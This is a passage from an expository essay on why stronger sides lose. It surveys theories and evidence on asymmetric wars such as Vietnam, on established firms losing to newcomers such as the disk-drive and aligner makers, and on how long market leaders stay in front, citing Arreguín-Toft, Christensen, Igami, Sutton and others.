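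To check whether outside help explained the result, Arreguín-Toft looked separately at cases in which the weaker side received none, splitting wars into phases where the strategies changed. The weaker side was still three times as likely to win when the two sides' strategies were opposite as when they matched. This suggests that strategy matters even without a foreign sponsor, but it does not measure how much a sponsor adds.

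The theory explains less of the record than these percentages suggest. In Arreguín-Toft's published list, the two sides used opposite strategies in only 22 wars, and the weaker side won 14 of them. About 70% of the stronger side's failures happened when the strategies matched, although under the theory it should win those wars. The spread of opposite strategies also cannot explain much of the decline in the stronger side's success rate. The share of wars with opposite strategies rose by about 16 percentage points between the first period and the last. If facing an opposite strategy lowers the stronger side's chance of winning from 76% to 37%, that rise would reduce its overall success rate by about 6 points, but the actual fall was 39 points.

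Errors in the list may hide some of the effect. A note in the article classes the American war in Vietnam as a contest between opposite strategies, but the list marks it as one between matching strategies. The list also marks the French wars in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as matching, although guerrillas fought in all three. Moving these four wars to the opposite-strategy group improves the weaker side's record there to 18 wins in 26. The spread of such wars would then explain about 12 of the 39 points, still less than a third.

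Other critics question the categories. Adam Cianciara's *How the Strong Lose Wars* finds the definition of barbarism confusing and inconsistent. A bombing campaign can count as barbarism because its planners continued it after they had good reason to doubt that it worked, so the same raids might be classified differently if the planners still believed in them.

Souva (2007), in a review of *How the Weak Win Wars*, points out that geography, technology and the type of government influence which strategies governments and rebels choose, and may also influence who wins. For example, people with mountains to hide in are both more likely to choose guerrilla warfare and harder to defeat. Souva adds that the book's data combine two quite different kinds of matching strategy, so a reader can't tell how often guerrillas lost, or how often attacks on civilians worked.

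### Unequal stakes

Andrew Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, had already explained these defeats by what each side stood to lose. The insurgents could not invade the great power's homeland, so its survival was never in question, but it occupied their country. The war was therefore total for the insurgents and limited for the great power. The great power could have sent more troops, but its people and politicians had other uses for the money and saw no reason to make large sacrifices. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, American forces there were only about 0.25% of the American population.

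In the contest formulas, a country with ten times its opponent's resources has no advantage if it commits 5% of them while its opponent commits half of its own.

Unequal stakes also determine how long each side will keep fighting. Suppose a great power values its aim at 100 units and loses 20 a year in the war, while the insurgents value independence at 1,000 units and lose 100 a year. If each side stops when its total losses reach the value of its aim, the great power leaves after five years, but the insurgents could have fought for ten, even though they lose five times as much each year.

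Guerrillas make a war harder for a great power to sustain by forcing it to choose between spreading out its troops to control territory and concentrating them. Small, scattered units are vulnerable to attack, but concentrating troops leaves most of the country to the guerrillas. Sending more troops can solve this problem, but it increases opposition at home. France held Indochina for more than 60 years with a local army of about 15,000, but had nearly 200,000 troops there when it gave up in 1954. It lost only 3% of that force at Dien Bien Phu that year, but the defeat ended the government's ability to continue the war.

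Mack's second example is Algeria. In 1957 French paratroopers broke the rebel organisation in Algiers, partly by torturing prisoners. The rebels never regained the military initiative, but reports of torture increased French opposition to the war, and Algeria became independent in 1962. A state can therefore defeat guerrillas by attacking civilians and still lose the war, which is why Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism a poor policy for states that want lasting political control.

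Mack thought that dictatorships fighting such wars would face quarrels over resources similar to those in democracies like France and the United States, but mostly within the ruling elite. He cited Portugal, a dictatorship whose leaders disagreed about whether to keep fighting in Africa. In April 1974, after he had finished the article, army officers overthrew the dictatorship, and Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975. Zhukov found in almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 that democracies were more likely than other governments to defeat insurgents, although the importance of this factor depended on how strictly one defined success.

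Arreguín-Toft raises three objections to Mack. The first is that powerful states often care a great deal about distant places. Britain fought the Boer republics in South Africa because it believed that its route to India, and so its empire, depended on the region. The second is that Mack's argument doesn't explain why some wars end quickly and others drag on, and the third is that it doesn't explain why the stronger side has lost more often over time. Cianciara adds the example of Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, which had far more at stake than Russia but lost within days.

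Mack can answer the objection about quick defeats, because he argued that insurgents succeed only if they avoid a decisive battle. Nineteenth-century African and Asian armies often lost because they met European troops in the open. Together, the two theories imply that strategy largely determines whether a war lasts, and the stakes determine who gives up first if it does. Arreguín-Toft accepts much of this, since in his account a long war defeats the stronger side by turning its public against the war.

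### Mechanised armies and outside support

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied only wars in which the rebels used guerrilla warfare. They object that Arreguín-Toft groups very different conflicts together, and his list includes the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Gulf War of 1991. Their own data cover 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Great powers won 81% of those they fought before the First World War and 40% of those they fought after it. The win rate of other states fell similarly, from 80% to 33%.

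Unequal stakes alone do not easily explain the decline among weaker states. A government that fights rebels on its own territory has a great deal to lose, so it should not tire as a distant occupier does. But Lyall and Wilson count a war as a victory only if the government made no political concessions, so the wars they don't count as victories include many in which rebels settled for seats in parliament or some local autonomy.

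Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline in victories over insurgents mainly to the way armies changed after 1914. Nineteenth-century soldiers got most of their food and fodder from the people around them, usually by force. This contact taught them the local languages and quarrels and helped them find out who supported the rebels. A modern army brings its own fuel, food and ammunition and travels in vehicles, so it learns little about the population. Lyall and Wilson call this "information starvation", and it leads the army to punish the wrong people and create more rebels.

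Across the 286 wars, governments with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Lyall and Wilson also compared how well two American divisions with different numbers of vehicles gathered information in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. This helps to separate the effect of vehicles from that of the period, which is harder with data on whole wars because armies acquired trucks and tanks in the same decades that nationalism spread and the superpowers began to arm each other's enemies. If mechanisation is the main cause, the wealth a great power spends on vehicles works against it in this kind of war.

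The government's side was also more likely to lose when it was a foreign occupier or when the insurgents had support from another country. The first finding fits Mack's argument, since an occupier can go home. Rough terrain made no difference. Souva notes that even without a sponsor, rebels may buy modern weapons on the open market, as many countries did from European arms makers before 1914. Data on official aid would not include such purchases.

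### How the United States lost in Vietnam

The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in March 1965 to keep it independent of the communist North. The United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million soldiers, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 soldiers. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, which includes allies that sent combat troops, the ratio was about 53 to one in favor of the American side, even after he halved the American figure. He describes four overlapping campaigns in the war.

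- American aircraft bombed the North from 1965 to 1968 to make it stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. The North built up its air defences and did not change its aims. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara eventually concluded that the bombing could not work.
- American troops fought North Vietnamese regular units and nearly always won, because they could call in artillery and aircraft. The North then put more of its effort into guerrilla warfare.
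- American units searched the countryside for the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. Their heavy firepower killed many civilians and turned others against them. US Marines had more success by living in villages alongside local militias, but this method was slow.
- The Phoenix programme captured or killed the guerrillas' organisers. It did serious damage, and Arreguín-Toft considers it the most successful American initiative of the war, although he classes it as a mild form of barbarism.

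The Americans lost the first and third of these campaigns and won the other two. In January 1968, during the Tet holiday, the communists attacked cities across South Vietnam and suffered very heavy losses. Arreguín-Toft judges that the North had lost militarily by 1969. But American leaders had promised an early victory, and the scale of the attack persuaded many Americans that victory was not near. The government refused a request for about 200,000 more troops, and President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run for another term.

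The Vietnam War killed about 58,000 Americans. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put the communist side's military dead at 1.1 million, about 19 times as many, from a much smaller population. North Vietnam's leaders accepted these losses because they wanted to unite the country and expected the Americans to leave eventually. Arreguín-Toft disputes that the American stake was small, because leaders in Washington believed their credibility with allies depended on the war. The American public did not value that credibility enough to keep fighting, which supports Mack's argument.

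The Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam with anti-aircraft missiles and other advanced weapons, and China sent food, arms and about 320,000 support troops over several years. The 53-to-one ratio leaves out this help. American leaders also feared that invading the North would bring China into the war, as it had in Korea, so they never invaded to remove the government that directed the fighting.

The last American combat troops left in 1973 under an agreement that let North Vietnamese soldiers stay in the South. Congress then cut military aid to South Vietnam from more than $2 billion in 1973 to about $700 million for 1975, while the North could still get weapons from its allies. Guerrilla warfare had helped to wear out the United States, but the North conquered the South in the spring of 1975 with its regular army, using tanks and artillery against an opponent that had lost most of its outside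 support.

The war in Afghanistan followed a similar sequence, and it shows how much a war's apparent winner can depend on when the outcome is judged. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's book contrasts the American victory there in 2002, after a few months, with the Soviet failure after ten years. But the Taliban regrouped, partly in Pakistan, and fought on as guerrillas. In August 2021, as the last American forces withdrew, the Afghan army collapsed and the Taliban entered Kabul.

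### What the great powers gave up

After 1975 the United States still had its territory, factories and nuclear weapons, and the world's largest economy. Vietnam gained control of its own country but no American resources, so the ratio of resources between the two hardly changed. France lost Algeria and became a nuclear power in the same few years. As Mack notes, none of the insurgents he studied could invade the country they were fighting, and even if they had destroyed its forces in the field, it could have raised new ones.

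Defeat still did damage at home. The Algerian war brought down France's system of government in 1958, and the African wars did the same in Portugal in 1974. The Soviet Union dissolved less than three years after it left Afghanistan, though its failing economy and the independence movements in its republics probably contributed much more than the war. Defeat can also reduce a power's resources directly when the rebels live inside its borders. The Ottoman empire lost land and taxpayers when it had to accept Greek independence after the war of the 1820s, in which Britain, France and Russia sided with the Greeks.

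Cianciara argues that the stronger side's aims explain many of these outcomes. A state is more likely to fail when it tries to change its opponent's political or social system than when it wants a specific concession. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia until Yugoslav troops left Kosovo, and did not have to replace the government. In Vietnam the United States needed a South Vietnamese state that could survive without American troops, and winning battles could not create one.

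The argument rests on a few wars, and it partly amounts to saying that hard tasks fail more often. But it identifies what the larger side could not achieve with its resources. These wars are therefore better evidence about whether a strong state can impose its will on a distant population than about whether it can survive or keep its rank.

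## Why established firms lose to newcomers, and why many do not

The Viet Minh and the Taliban won control of their own countries but left the great powers' home economies intact. A new firm that beats an established one, however, takes the customers whose money paid for the older firm's engineers and factories. The established firm usually starts with more money, staff and experience, and in some well-known cases it had already built the product that later hurt it. Economists explain such losses by incentives, since a firm gains less from a new product that replaces one it already sells. Management scholars study how people in large firms notice, understand and fund new ideas.

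### Replacement and pre-emption

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to a newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and an invention would let its owner earn 120 a year from the same market. The monopolist gains only 20, because the new profit replaces the old one, while a newcomer gains all 120. If the invention costs the equivalent of 50 a year to develop, the newcomer will develop it and the monopolist will not. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

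Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982. Suppose a rival's new product would cut a monopolist's profit from 100 to 40 and earn the rival 40. The monopolist will pay up to 60 to patent the product first, but the rival will pay at most 40, so the monopolist pre-empts it. This holds whenever two competing firms would earn less in total than a monopolist, which is usually the case because competition lowers prices.

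If the monopolist does nothing, it keeps its 100 a year in Arrow's example but loses 60 of that in Gilbert and Newbery's. The incumbent's incentive therefore depends on how likely somebody else is to invent the product soon.

Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) models firms whose research spending raises their chance of success but does not guarantee it. In the model, the incumbent spends less than the challenger if the invention would give its owner most of the market.

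A simplified version shows why. Suppose the incumbent and the newcomer spend the same on research, and each invents the product at a rate of h a year. The interest rate r is 10%, so a steady 100 a year is worth 1,000 today. Leaving out research costs, which are the same for both, a firm's position while the race lasts is worth

V = (π + h·W + h·L)/(r + 2h)

where π is its current yearly profit, W is what its business would be worth if it won, and L is what its business would be worth if it lost. Inventing the product today gains the firm W − V. In the table, "shared market" uses Gilbert and Newbery's figures, and "whole market" uses Arrow's, with nothing for the loser.

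| Each firm's rate of invention | Shared market: incumbent gains | Shared market: newcomer gains | Whole market: incumbent gains | Whole market: newcomer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 400 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 10% a year | 200 | 267 | 467 | 800 |
| 20% a year | 240 | 240 | 520 | 720 |
| 50% a year | 273 | 218 | 564 | 655 |

The newcomer has much more to gain when the invention is far off, but the incumbent's fear of losing its monopoly grows as the invention gets closer. If a successful newcomer would only share the market, the incumbent has the stronger incentive once each firm's rate is above 20% a year. If the winner takes the whole market, the newcomer always has more to gain, because both firms would win the same market but the incumbent would give up its existing profit.

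Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery implicitly assumed that nobody can sell a patent. Suppose the monopolist could develop the product for 55 and the rival for 20. If patents cannot be sold, the monopolist spends 55 to avoid losing 60. If they can, the rival can develop the product and sell the patent to the monopolist for 50, which leaves both better off. The more efficient inventor then wins the patent race, but the monopolist still keeps its market.

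A head start in research can also discourage rivals from competing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) notes that in some earlier models, with no uncertainty about progress, even a tiny lead was enough to make a follower give up, because it knew the leader could match any increase in its pace. The leader could then slow down. In other models, past research did not affect a firm's present chance of success, so no firm could get ahead and all competed hard until one succeeded. A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might leapfrog the leader, for instance through a lucky discovery or by speeding up before the leader notices.

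### Architectural innovation

Incentives alone cannot explain why a firm invests heavily in a new product and still fails. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied this problem among makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They distinguished between knowing how each component works and knowing how the components work together. An architectural innovation changes how the components fit together but leaves their basic designs largely unchanged.

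Their simplest example is a maker of large ceiling fans that has to compete with the first portable fan. Its engineers understand blades, motors and controls, but these parts affect each other differently in a small fan. The firm's departments, routines and habits reflect the old arrangement. Engineers have learned which questions to ask other teams and which to ignore, so they may not realise that the answers have changed.

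Early aligners pressed the mask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, against the wafer, which damaged both. Proximity aligners left a tiny gap between them. Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of the older machines, added a gap-setting mechanism to its existing design, while Canon redesigned the machine so that the parts worked well together. When customers complained that Kasper's machine was inaccurate, its engineers blamed the customers' own processing, which had often been the cause with the older machines. They also examined Canon's aligner and dismissed it as a copy of their own.

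Each generation of aligners had a different leader:

| Generation | Leading firm | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt | 44% |
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% |

In nearly every case, the established firms had invested heavily in the next generation. A head start in experience can therefore become a disadvantage, because engineers apply old lessons where they no longer hold.

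Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, tried to separate the economic explanation from the organisational one in the same industry, and found evidence for both. Established firms invested less than newcomers in radical innovations, as the replacement effect predicts, and got less from what they did spend. The industry had few firms and only five generations of machines, so the study shows how this kind of failure happens but not how common it is.

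### Disk drives and disruptive innovation

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, thought that leading firms could fail even when they understood the new technology. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he considered the computer disk-drive industry the nearest equivalent in business to fruit flies, which geneticists study because a generation passes so quickly. The industry's products and leading firms also changed often.

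Disk drives shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, then 3.5. The 8-inch drives of about 1980 stored far less than makers of mainframe computers wanted, but they suited minicomputers, which were smaller. By Christensen's count, two thirds of the established 14-inch makers never sold an 8-inch drive, and the rest were about two years late. The 8-inch drives improved until they could serve mainframes too, and the independent 14-inch makers eventually left the industry.

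Christensen called such products disruptive. They start out worse by the standards of the leader's customers but are cheaper, smaller or simpler, so they appeal to people the leader neglects. They then improve until they take the main market. He contrasted them with sustaining innovations, which make products better for existing customers. Established disk-drive firms nearly always led in sustaining innovations, even very expensive ones.

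A newcomer's product can take the market without ever matching the leader's performance. Suppose the main customers need 100 megabytes of storage, and their needs grow by 20% a year. The leader's drive holds 100 megabytes and the newcomer's holds 25, and both capacities grow by 50% a year. After about six years, customers need 310 megabytes, the newcomer's drive holds 310, and the leader's holds 1,240, still four times as much. Customers cannot use the leader's extra space, a situation Christensen called overshoot, so they choose the newcomer's cheaper drive.

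Christensen's best-known example is Seagate Technology, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives. Its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985, but its main customers made desktop computers and wanted more storage, not a smaller drive, so managers cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals, which former Seagate employees helped found, began selling 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers in 1987, and Seagate followed in 1988. Christensen argues that Seagate's managers erred by listening to customers and investing where profits were highest, as good managers normally do.

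### Testing Christensen's cases

The historian Jill Lepore attacked this account in a 2014 New Yorker essay, *The Disruption Machine*. In a passage quoted by the education blog e-Literate, she complained that the evidence in Christensen's book was a set of "handpicked case studies". Kennedy's *Disruptive innovation and the future of news* summarises her argument that the disk-drive companies newcomers had supposedly ruined did quite well. Seagate was the largest firm in the industry in 1997, the year Christensen's book appeared, while most of the newcomers he praised later disappeared.

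Christensen angrily rejected Lepore's criticism, but the two were partly measuring different things. He asked whether a leader stayed in front when the product changed, and she asked whether the company survived and grew. Seagate lost its lead in the new format for a few years but stayed in business. Lepore's objection to the choice of cases is harder to answer, because Christensen's examples have the same bias as any collection of famous upsets.

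Christensen had blamed earlier negative results on crude statistics and said that only detailed historical cases could test his theory. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh therefore tested it on the 77 examples in his first two books on the subject. They asked 79 experts which of four elements of the theory each example had. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the element as present.

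| Element of the theory | Cases without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leading firms were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) | local butchers before large-scale meatpacking |
| The improvements went beyond what customers could use | 60 (78%) | surgery before endoscopy |
| Leading firms could have responded | 30 (39%) | postal services facing email |
| Leading firms lost substantial market share | 29 (38%) | department stores facing catalogue sales |

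Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements. Given how often each element occurred, four or five cases would have had all four by chance if the elements were unrelated. Christensen had chosen the cases to illustrate his theory, so the sample should have favoured it.

*Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), an economist's post on Digitopoly, objects that King and Baatartogtokh took the theory very literally. Most of the mismatches they found concern overshoot, where a leader's product offers more than customers want, and a leader could ignore a cheap product for too long even without overshoot. But overshoot is the theory's reason why customers stop paying for better performance, so without it the theory needs another explanation of why they switch.

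Later in 2015, Christensen and two co-authors replied to the wider debate in the Harvard Business Review, arguing that people used "disruption" for almost any upset. They said that disruptive products do not always succeed, and that Uber was not disruptive because it started with ordinary taxi customers. A narrower definition removes some counterexamples, but the theory then explains fewer of the leaders' losses. Forecasts based on the theory have also failed. Christensen doubted that the iPhone would succeed, and in 1995 he and a co-author warned that disk-drive firms were wrongly neglecting the new 1.8-inch format. An executive at Conner Peripherals disagreed with them and turned out to be right. King and Baatartogtokh note that nobody makes 1.8-inch drives any more.

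More recent work has not settled the argument. Konno (2026) reviewed 149 documents on disruptive innovation, listed the unresolved issues and proposed another definition. The review organises existing research and does not include a new count of upsets, so King and Baatartogtokh's check remains more informative about how well the original examples fit the theory.

### Other reasons leaders lose

In at least 30% of the 77 cases, a change such as new highways or the internet had opened so many opportunities that newcomers outnumbered the established firms. Suppose 10 established firms and 190 newcomers each try a different way of selling online, and an established firm is five times as likely as a newcomer to find the best one. The chance that a newcomer finds it is still 79%. A historian who looks only at the winner will therefore usually find a newcomer, even though each established firm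 had better odds than each newcomer.

In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions gave large producers a new cost advantage, and only a few firms could survive. For example, refrigerated rail wagons let a few big meatpackers replace butchers across the country. Old commitments also weakened some leaders before their challengers arrived. American steel firms had promised expensive pensions and health care while trade barriers protected them, and could no longer afford them once foreign steel came in. A firm can therefore accumulate liabilities as well as useful resources.

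Even a leader that responds quickly may not be able to save its business. According to King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017), Kodak was for a time the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market. But digital cameras brought in little profit, because customers no longer had to keep buying film, and Kodak's main skills were in chemistry. It went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals and thin films to make other products, such as coatings for flat screens, and by 2017 digital cameras made up only about 5% of its business. Fujifilm survived by leaving most of its old market, so it would look like a failure if judged only by its share of photography.

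Leaders also respond successfully more often than famous stories suggest. Disney worked with the computer-animation studio Pixar and eventually bought it, much as Salant's model would predict. Christensen himself co-wrote a teaching case about a start-up that planned a camera as thin as a credit card and hoped large firms would ignore it. An established competitor released a better camera and drove the start-up out of the market.

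### How much cannibalisation explains

The disk-drive industry also provides the most direct estimate of the replacement effect. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017) uses data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to study the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. In Igami's model, firms decide whether to adopt the new format, wait or leave the industry, based partly on what they expect rivals to do. He estimated the costs of entering and adopting from firms' actual choices, then calculated how quickly established firms would have moved if the new drives had not taken sales from their old ones.

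Igami found that this loss of a firm's own sales, which economists call cannibalisation, explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers. The estimate in an earlier version, Igami (2013), was 51%. Established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals and could adopt the new format more cheaply than newcomers could enter, but they still moved later. Like Britain before *Dreadnought*, they had the most to lose from the new product because they had the most to replace.

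These results support Christensen's view that established firms were capable of making the new drives, but they suggest a different reason for the delay. On Igami's account, a manager who fully understood the threat might still have waited, because selling the old drives for longer was worth more. The model assumes that firms look ahead and calculate well, so it cannot show directly what managers were thinking. It also leaves up to 43% of the gap unexplained, and habit and attention to existing customers could account for some of that.

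King also cites research on disk-drive makers that contradicts Christensen's basic predictions. Firms with more experience in earlier formats were more likely to enter new ones, so experience did not generally stop them from seeing new markets. The disk-drive industry is also an extreme case of turnover among leading firms. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that the industry's leaders changed several times in forty years, while Intel dominated microprocessors for almost fifty.

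Turnover slowed even in disk drives. Igami and Uetake (2016) report that about a dozen global manufacturers consolidated into three over twenty years. The three were Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba, all of which were selling drives before 1990. In 1996 Seagate bought Conner Peripherals, the newcomer that had beaten it to the 3.5-inch market.

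## How long market leaders stay in front

The histories of disk drives and microprocessors suggest opposite answers to how long leading firms stay in front. Economists have argued over the general case for decades. Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as a process of "creative destruction", in which firms with better products keep displacing older ones. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *Scale and Scope* (1990) that leaders tend to stay in front because they have built factories, sales networks and skills that rivals cannot quickly match.

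Sutton (2004) pointed out in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* that neither side had a standard for what counts as long. He used the benchmark introduced earlier, how long a leader would stay in front by chance, and modelled the gap between two firms as a random walk, in which one change in the gap doesn't help predict the next. If Chandler is right, a leader whose margin shrinks should tend to win it back, whereas if Schumpeter is right, the margin should tend to shrink further.

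Chance can keep a firm in front for a long time, even without the large initial lead in the earlier example. Suppose two equal firms toss a coin every year, and the winner takes one point of market share from the loser. Over 20 years, there is a 35% chance that one of them is never behind. The mathematician William Feller considered such long leads the most surprising result in the study of random processes.

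### The test on Japanese industries

Sutton collected yearly market shares for 45 narrowly defined Japanese manufacturing industries, including beer, margarine, cash registers and colour film, mostly from 1974 to 1999. He chose Japan partly because mergers were rare there. Only one merger in the data involved leading firms, so nearly every change of leader happened because one firm outsold another.

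The benchmark depends on how much market shares move by chance. Sutton found that the variance of a firm's yearly change in share, measured in percentage points, is proportional to its share. The typical change therefore rises with the square root of share, so if a firm with 10% of the market typically gains or loses 1 point a year, a firm with 40% typically gains or loses 2. He explains this by treating a firm as a collection of products whose gains and losses are independent. A larger firm has more products, so more of their gains and losses cancel out.

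If m is a firm's share and the typical yearly change is k√m, then √m typically changes by k/2 a year, whatever the firm's size. If the leader's and follower's changes are independent, the gap √m<sub>1</sub> − √m<sub>2</sub> between them is a random walk with a typical yearly step of k/√2. In the data, the correlation between the two firms' changes was close to zero, except in four highly concentrated industries.

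Suppose the leader has 36% of the market and the follower 25%, so the square roots of their shares differ by 1. With the yearly changes in the example above, the follower has about a 20% chance of passing the leader within 15 years. If the yearly changes are twice as large, the chance is nearly 50%.

Sutton simulated this process for each industry, using its own record of share changes, and counted how often the second firm should have passed the first.

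| Years after the start | Industries where the second firm had passed the first | Random-walk prediction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

The lead changed 11 times in 15 years, and nine of those changes happened in the first five years. Leaders lasted somewhat longer than chance predicts, but 11 changes is well within the range that a random walk could produce. When Sutton repeated the count from other starting years, he again tended to find fewer changes than predicted, and in two of the four counts the number was outside the 95% range.

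His other test does not require estimating how volatile each industry is. It starts when one firm overtakes another, so the two are roughly level, and divides the remaining years into two halves. In a random walk, the chance that the lead changes hands again during the second half is exactly one half, however volatile the industry, because larger yearly changes carry the firms further apart in the first half but also make the gap easier to close in the second. If the firm that moved ahead is really the better one, it should pull away, making another change of lead less likely.

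Eighteen industries had a change of lead early enough for this test. In five of them, the lead changed again in the later half. A random walk would produce nine such industries on average, and five or fewer about 4.8% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that some leaders had a real advantage. The result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level in a test that also allowed for unusually short leads.

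Sutton's data left out the smallest firms but added any that grew large, and none of those additions overtook a leader. This is a useful check on stories of newcomers displacing market leaders, because he did not choose industries where that had happened. But he could include only industries with a continuous record of more than 20 years, which may have excluded some of the most disrupted markets.

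These counts come from the working paper. Sutton (2007), in the published American Economic Review article based on 45 industries over 23 years, claims only that "at least some industries" have longer spells of leadership than the benchmark. Lien (2006), in *How Long Is Long, and How Short Is Short?*, a blog post that shortly preceded the article, likewise reports that the findings lean towards Chandler's view but that several industries are consistent with a random walk.

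Sutton doubted that any single mechanism explains the average. New products constantly appeared in both cash registers and margarine, but market shares swung widely in cash registers and hardly moved in margarine, where rivals copied each success at once. Japanese brewers competed over new bottles and cans in the late 1970s without much effect on their shares. In the 1980s Asahi, the fourth-largest brewer, introduced a dry beer, its rivals were slow to respond, and it rose to second place. Whether a leader stayed in front depended partly on whether it recognised which challenge was serious, and outsiders could hardly have measured that in advance.

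### Lasting profits

A firm can keep its market share and still lose its profits if it has to cut prices. Dennis Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) found that, among large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972, unusually high profits tended to fall towards the average but did not disappear entirely. According to Sutton, Mueller acknowledged that his view of how persistent these profits were was subjective.

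Later studies of profit persistence often use the rule

π<sub>t</sub> = α + λ·π<sub>t−1</sub>

where π<sub>t</sub> is a firm's profit rate in year t, measured as percentage points above the average. The number λ is the share of last year's excess that carries over, and α is what the firm gains each year from any permanent advantage. If λ is below 1, the excess settles at α/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.5 and α at 1, a firm that starts 10 points above average falls to 6 points after a year, 4 after two and 3 after three, and eventually settles at 2. Most of its head start disappears within a few years, but a small advantage remains for as long as α does.

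### Being first and being ahead

Many managers believe that the first firm to enter a market gains a lasting advantage, but the survey evidence for this is weak. In PIMS, a large database, firms that described themselves as pioneers had an average market share of about 30%, and almost half led their markets. But 52% of the firms in the database described themselves as pioneers, sometimes including several competitors in one market. The surveys also missed every pioneer that had already failed.

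Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, looked for the true pioneers in magazines and books, preferring those written when each market was young. They studied 50 product categories and calculated results for 36. They also identified the "early leader" in each category, the firm with the largest market share when the market began to grow quickly.

| | Self-described pioneers in PIMS | True pioneers | Early leaders |
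|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | left out | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | about 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | almost half | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average. Chux was the first disposable nappy, in 1950, but Procter & Gamble won the market with Pampers, introduced in 1961. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951, but IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for only five years.

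Survivor bias explains about half of the difference between the 30% and 10% shares, because pioneers that survived averaged 19%. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to surveys that wrongly counted early leaders as pioneers. Managers at a successful firm may come to believe that it was first, especially when nobody from the earlier firm remains to dispute this.

Early leaders are by definition firms that had already won the early contest, and most late entrants presumably had not, so the early leaders' success does not show that entering late is an advantage. The comparison is more useful for distinguishing a head start in time from a head start in resources. IBM and Procter & Gamble were new to these markets but already large, and Golder and Tellis think that early leaders succeeded because they committed large resources. Pioneers therefore sometimes lost to richer firms.

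The 47% failure rate depends on the definition of failure. Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as failed when sales under its original brand ended. A critic named Rooney objected in the Los Angeles Times (1996) that many start-ups disappear because their owners sell them at a profit.

Whether a firm counts as a pioneer also depends on how its market is defined. In their 2012 handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery object to counting Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, because it pioneered copying on plain paper. Golder and Tellis reply that anyone can turn a leader into a pioneer by defining its market narrowly enough, and that no evidence could then count against the advantage of being first.

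Lieberman and Montgomery argue that being first helps only where something protects the lead. They list four possibilities:

- The pioneer can keep its technology to itself through patents, secrecy or faster learning.
- It can acquire scarce assets first, such as the best locations or a place in customers' minds.
- Customers find it costly to switch to another supplier.
- The product becomes more useful as more people use it, as in Arthur's model of lock-in.

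Latecomers have advantages too, because they can copy the technology, hire trained workers and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. The chapter cites Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of what the pioneers had spent, and that they copied 60% of them within four years. It also cites a study of PIMS firms in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Whether pioneers have an advantage can therefore depend on when profits are measured.

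In *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories, pioneers did better where customers valued variety, and worse where customers cared most about quality and where later entrants could use much better technology. A pioneer can still keep its position through several changes of technology if it uses current profits to fund the next one. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Samsung did this in memory chips, using the high early profits from each generation to be first in the next. Gillette overtook Star, the pioneer in safety razors, and kept its lead by introducing new razors that took sales from its own older ones.

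*Key Elements of Long Term Market Leadership*, a summary from the Advertising Research Foundation, reports that half of leading brands lose their lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. Brands rarely regain a lost lead. They would do so often if market shares followed a random walk, since a brand that has just lost its lead is still close behind. As with Sutton's 18 industries, this suggests that the new leader usually has some real advantage.

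### Whether American leaders have become harder to displace

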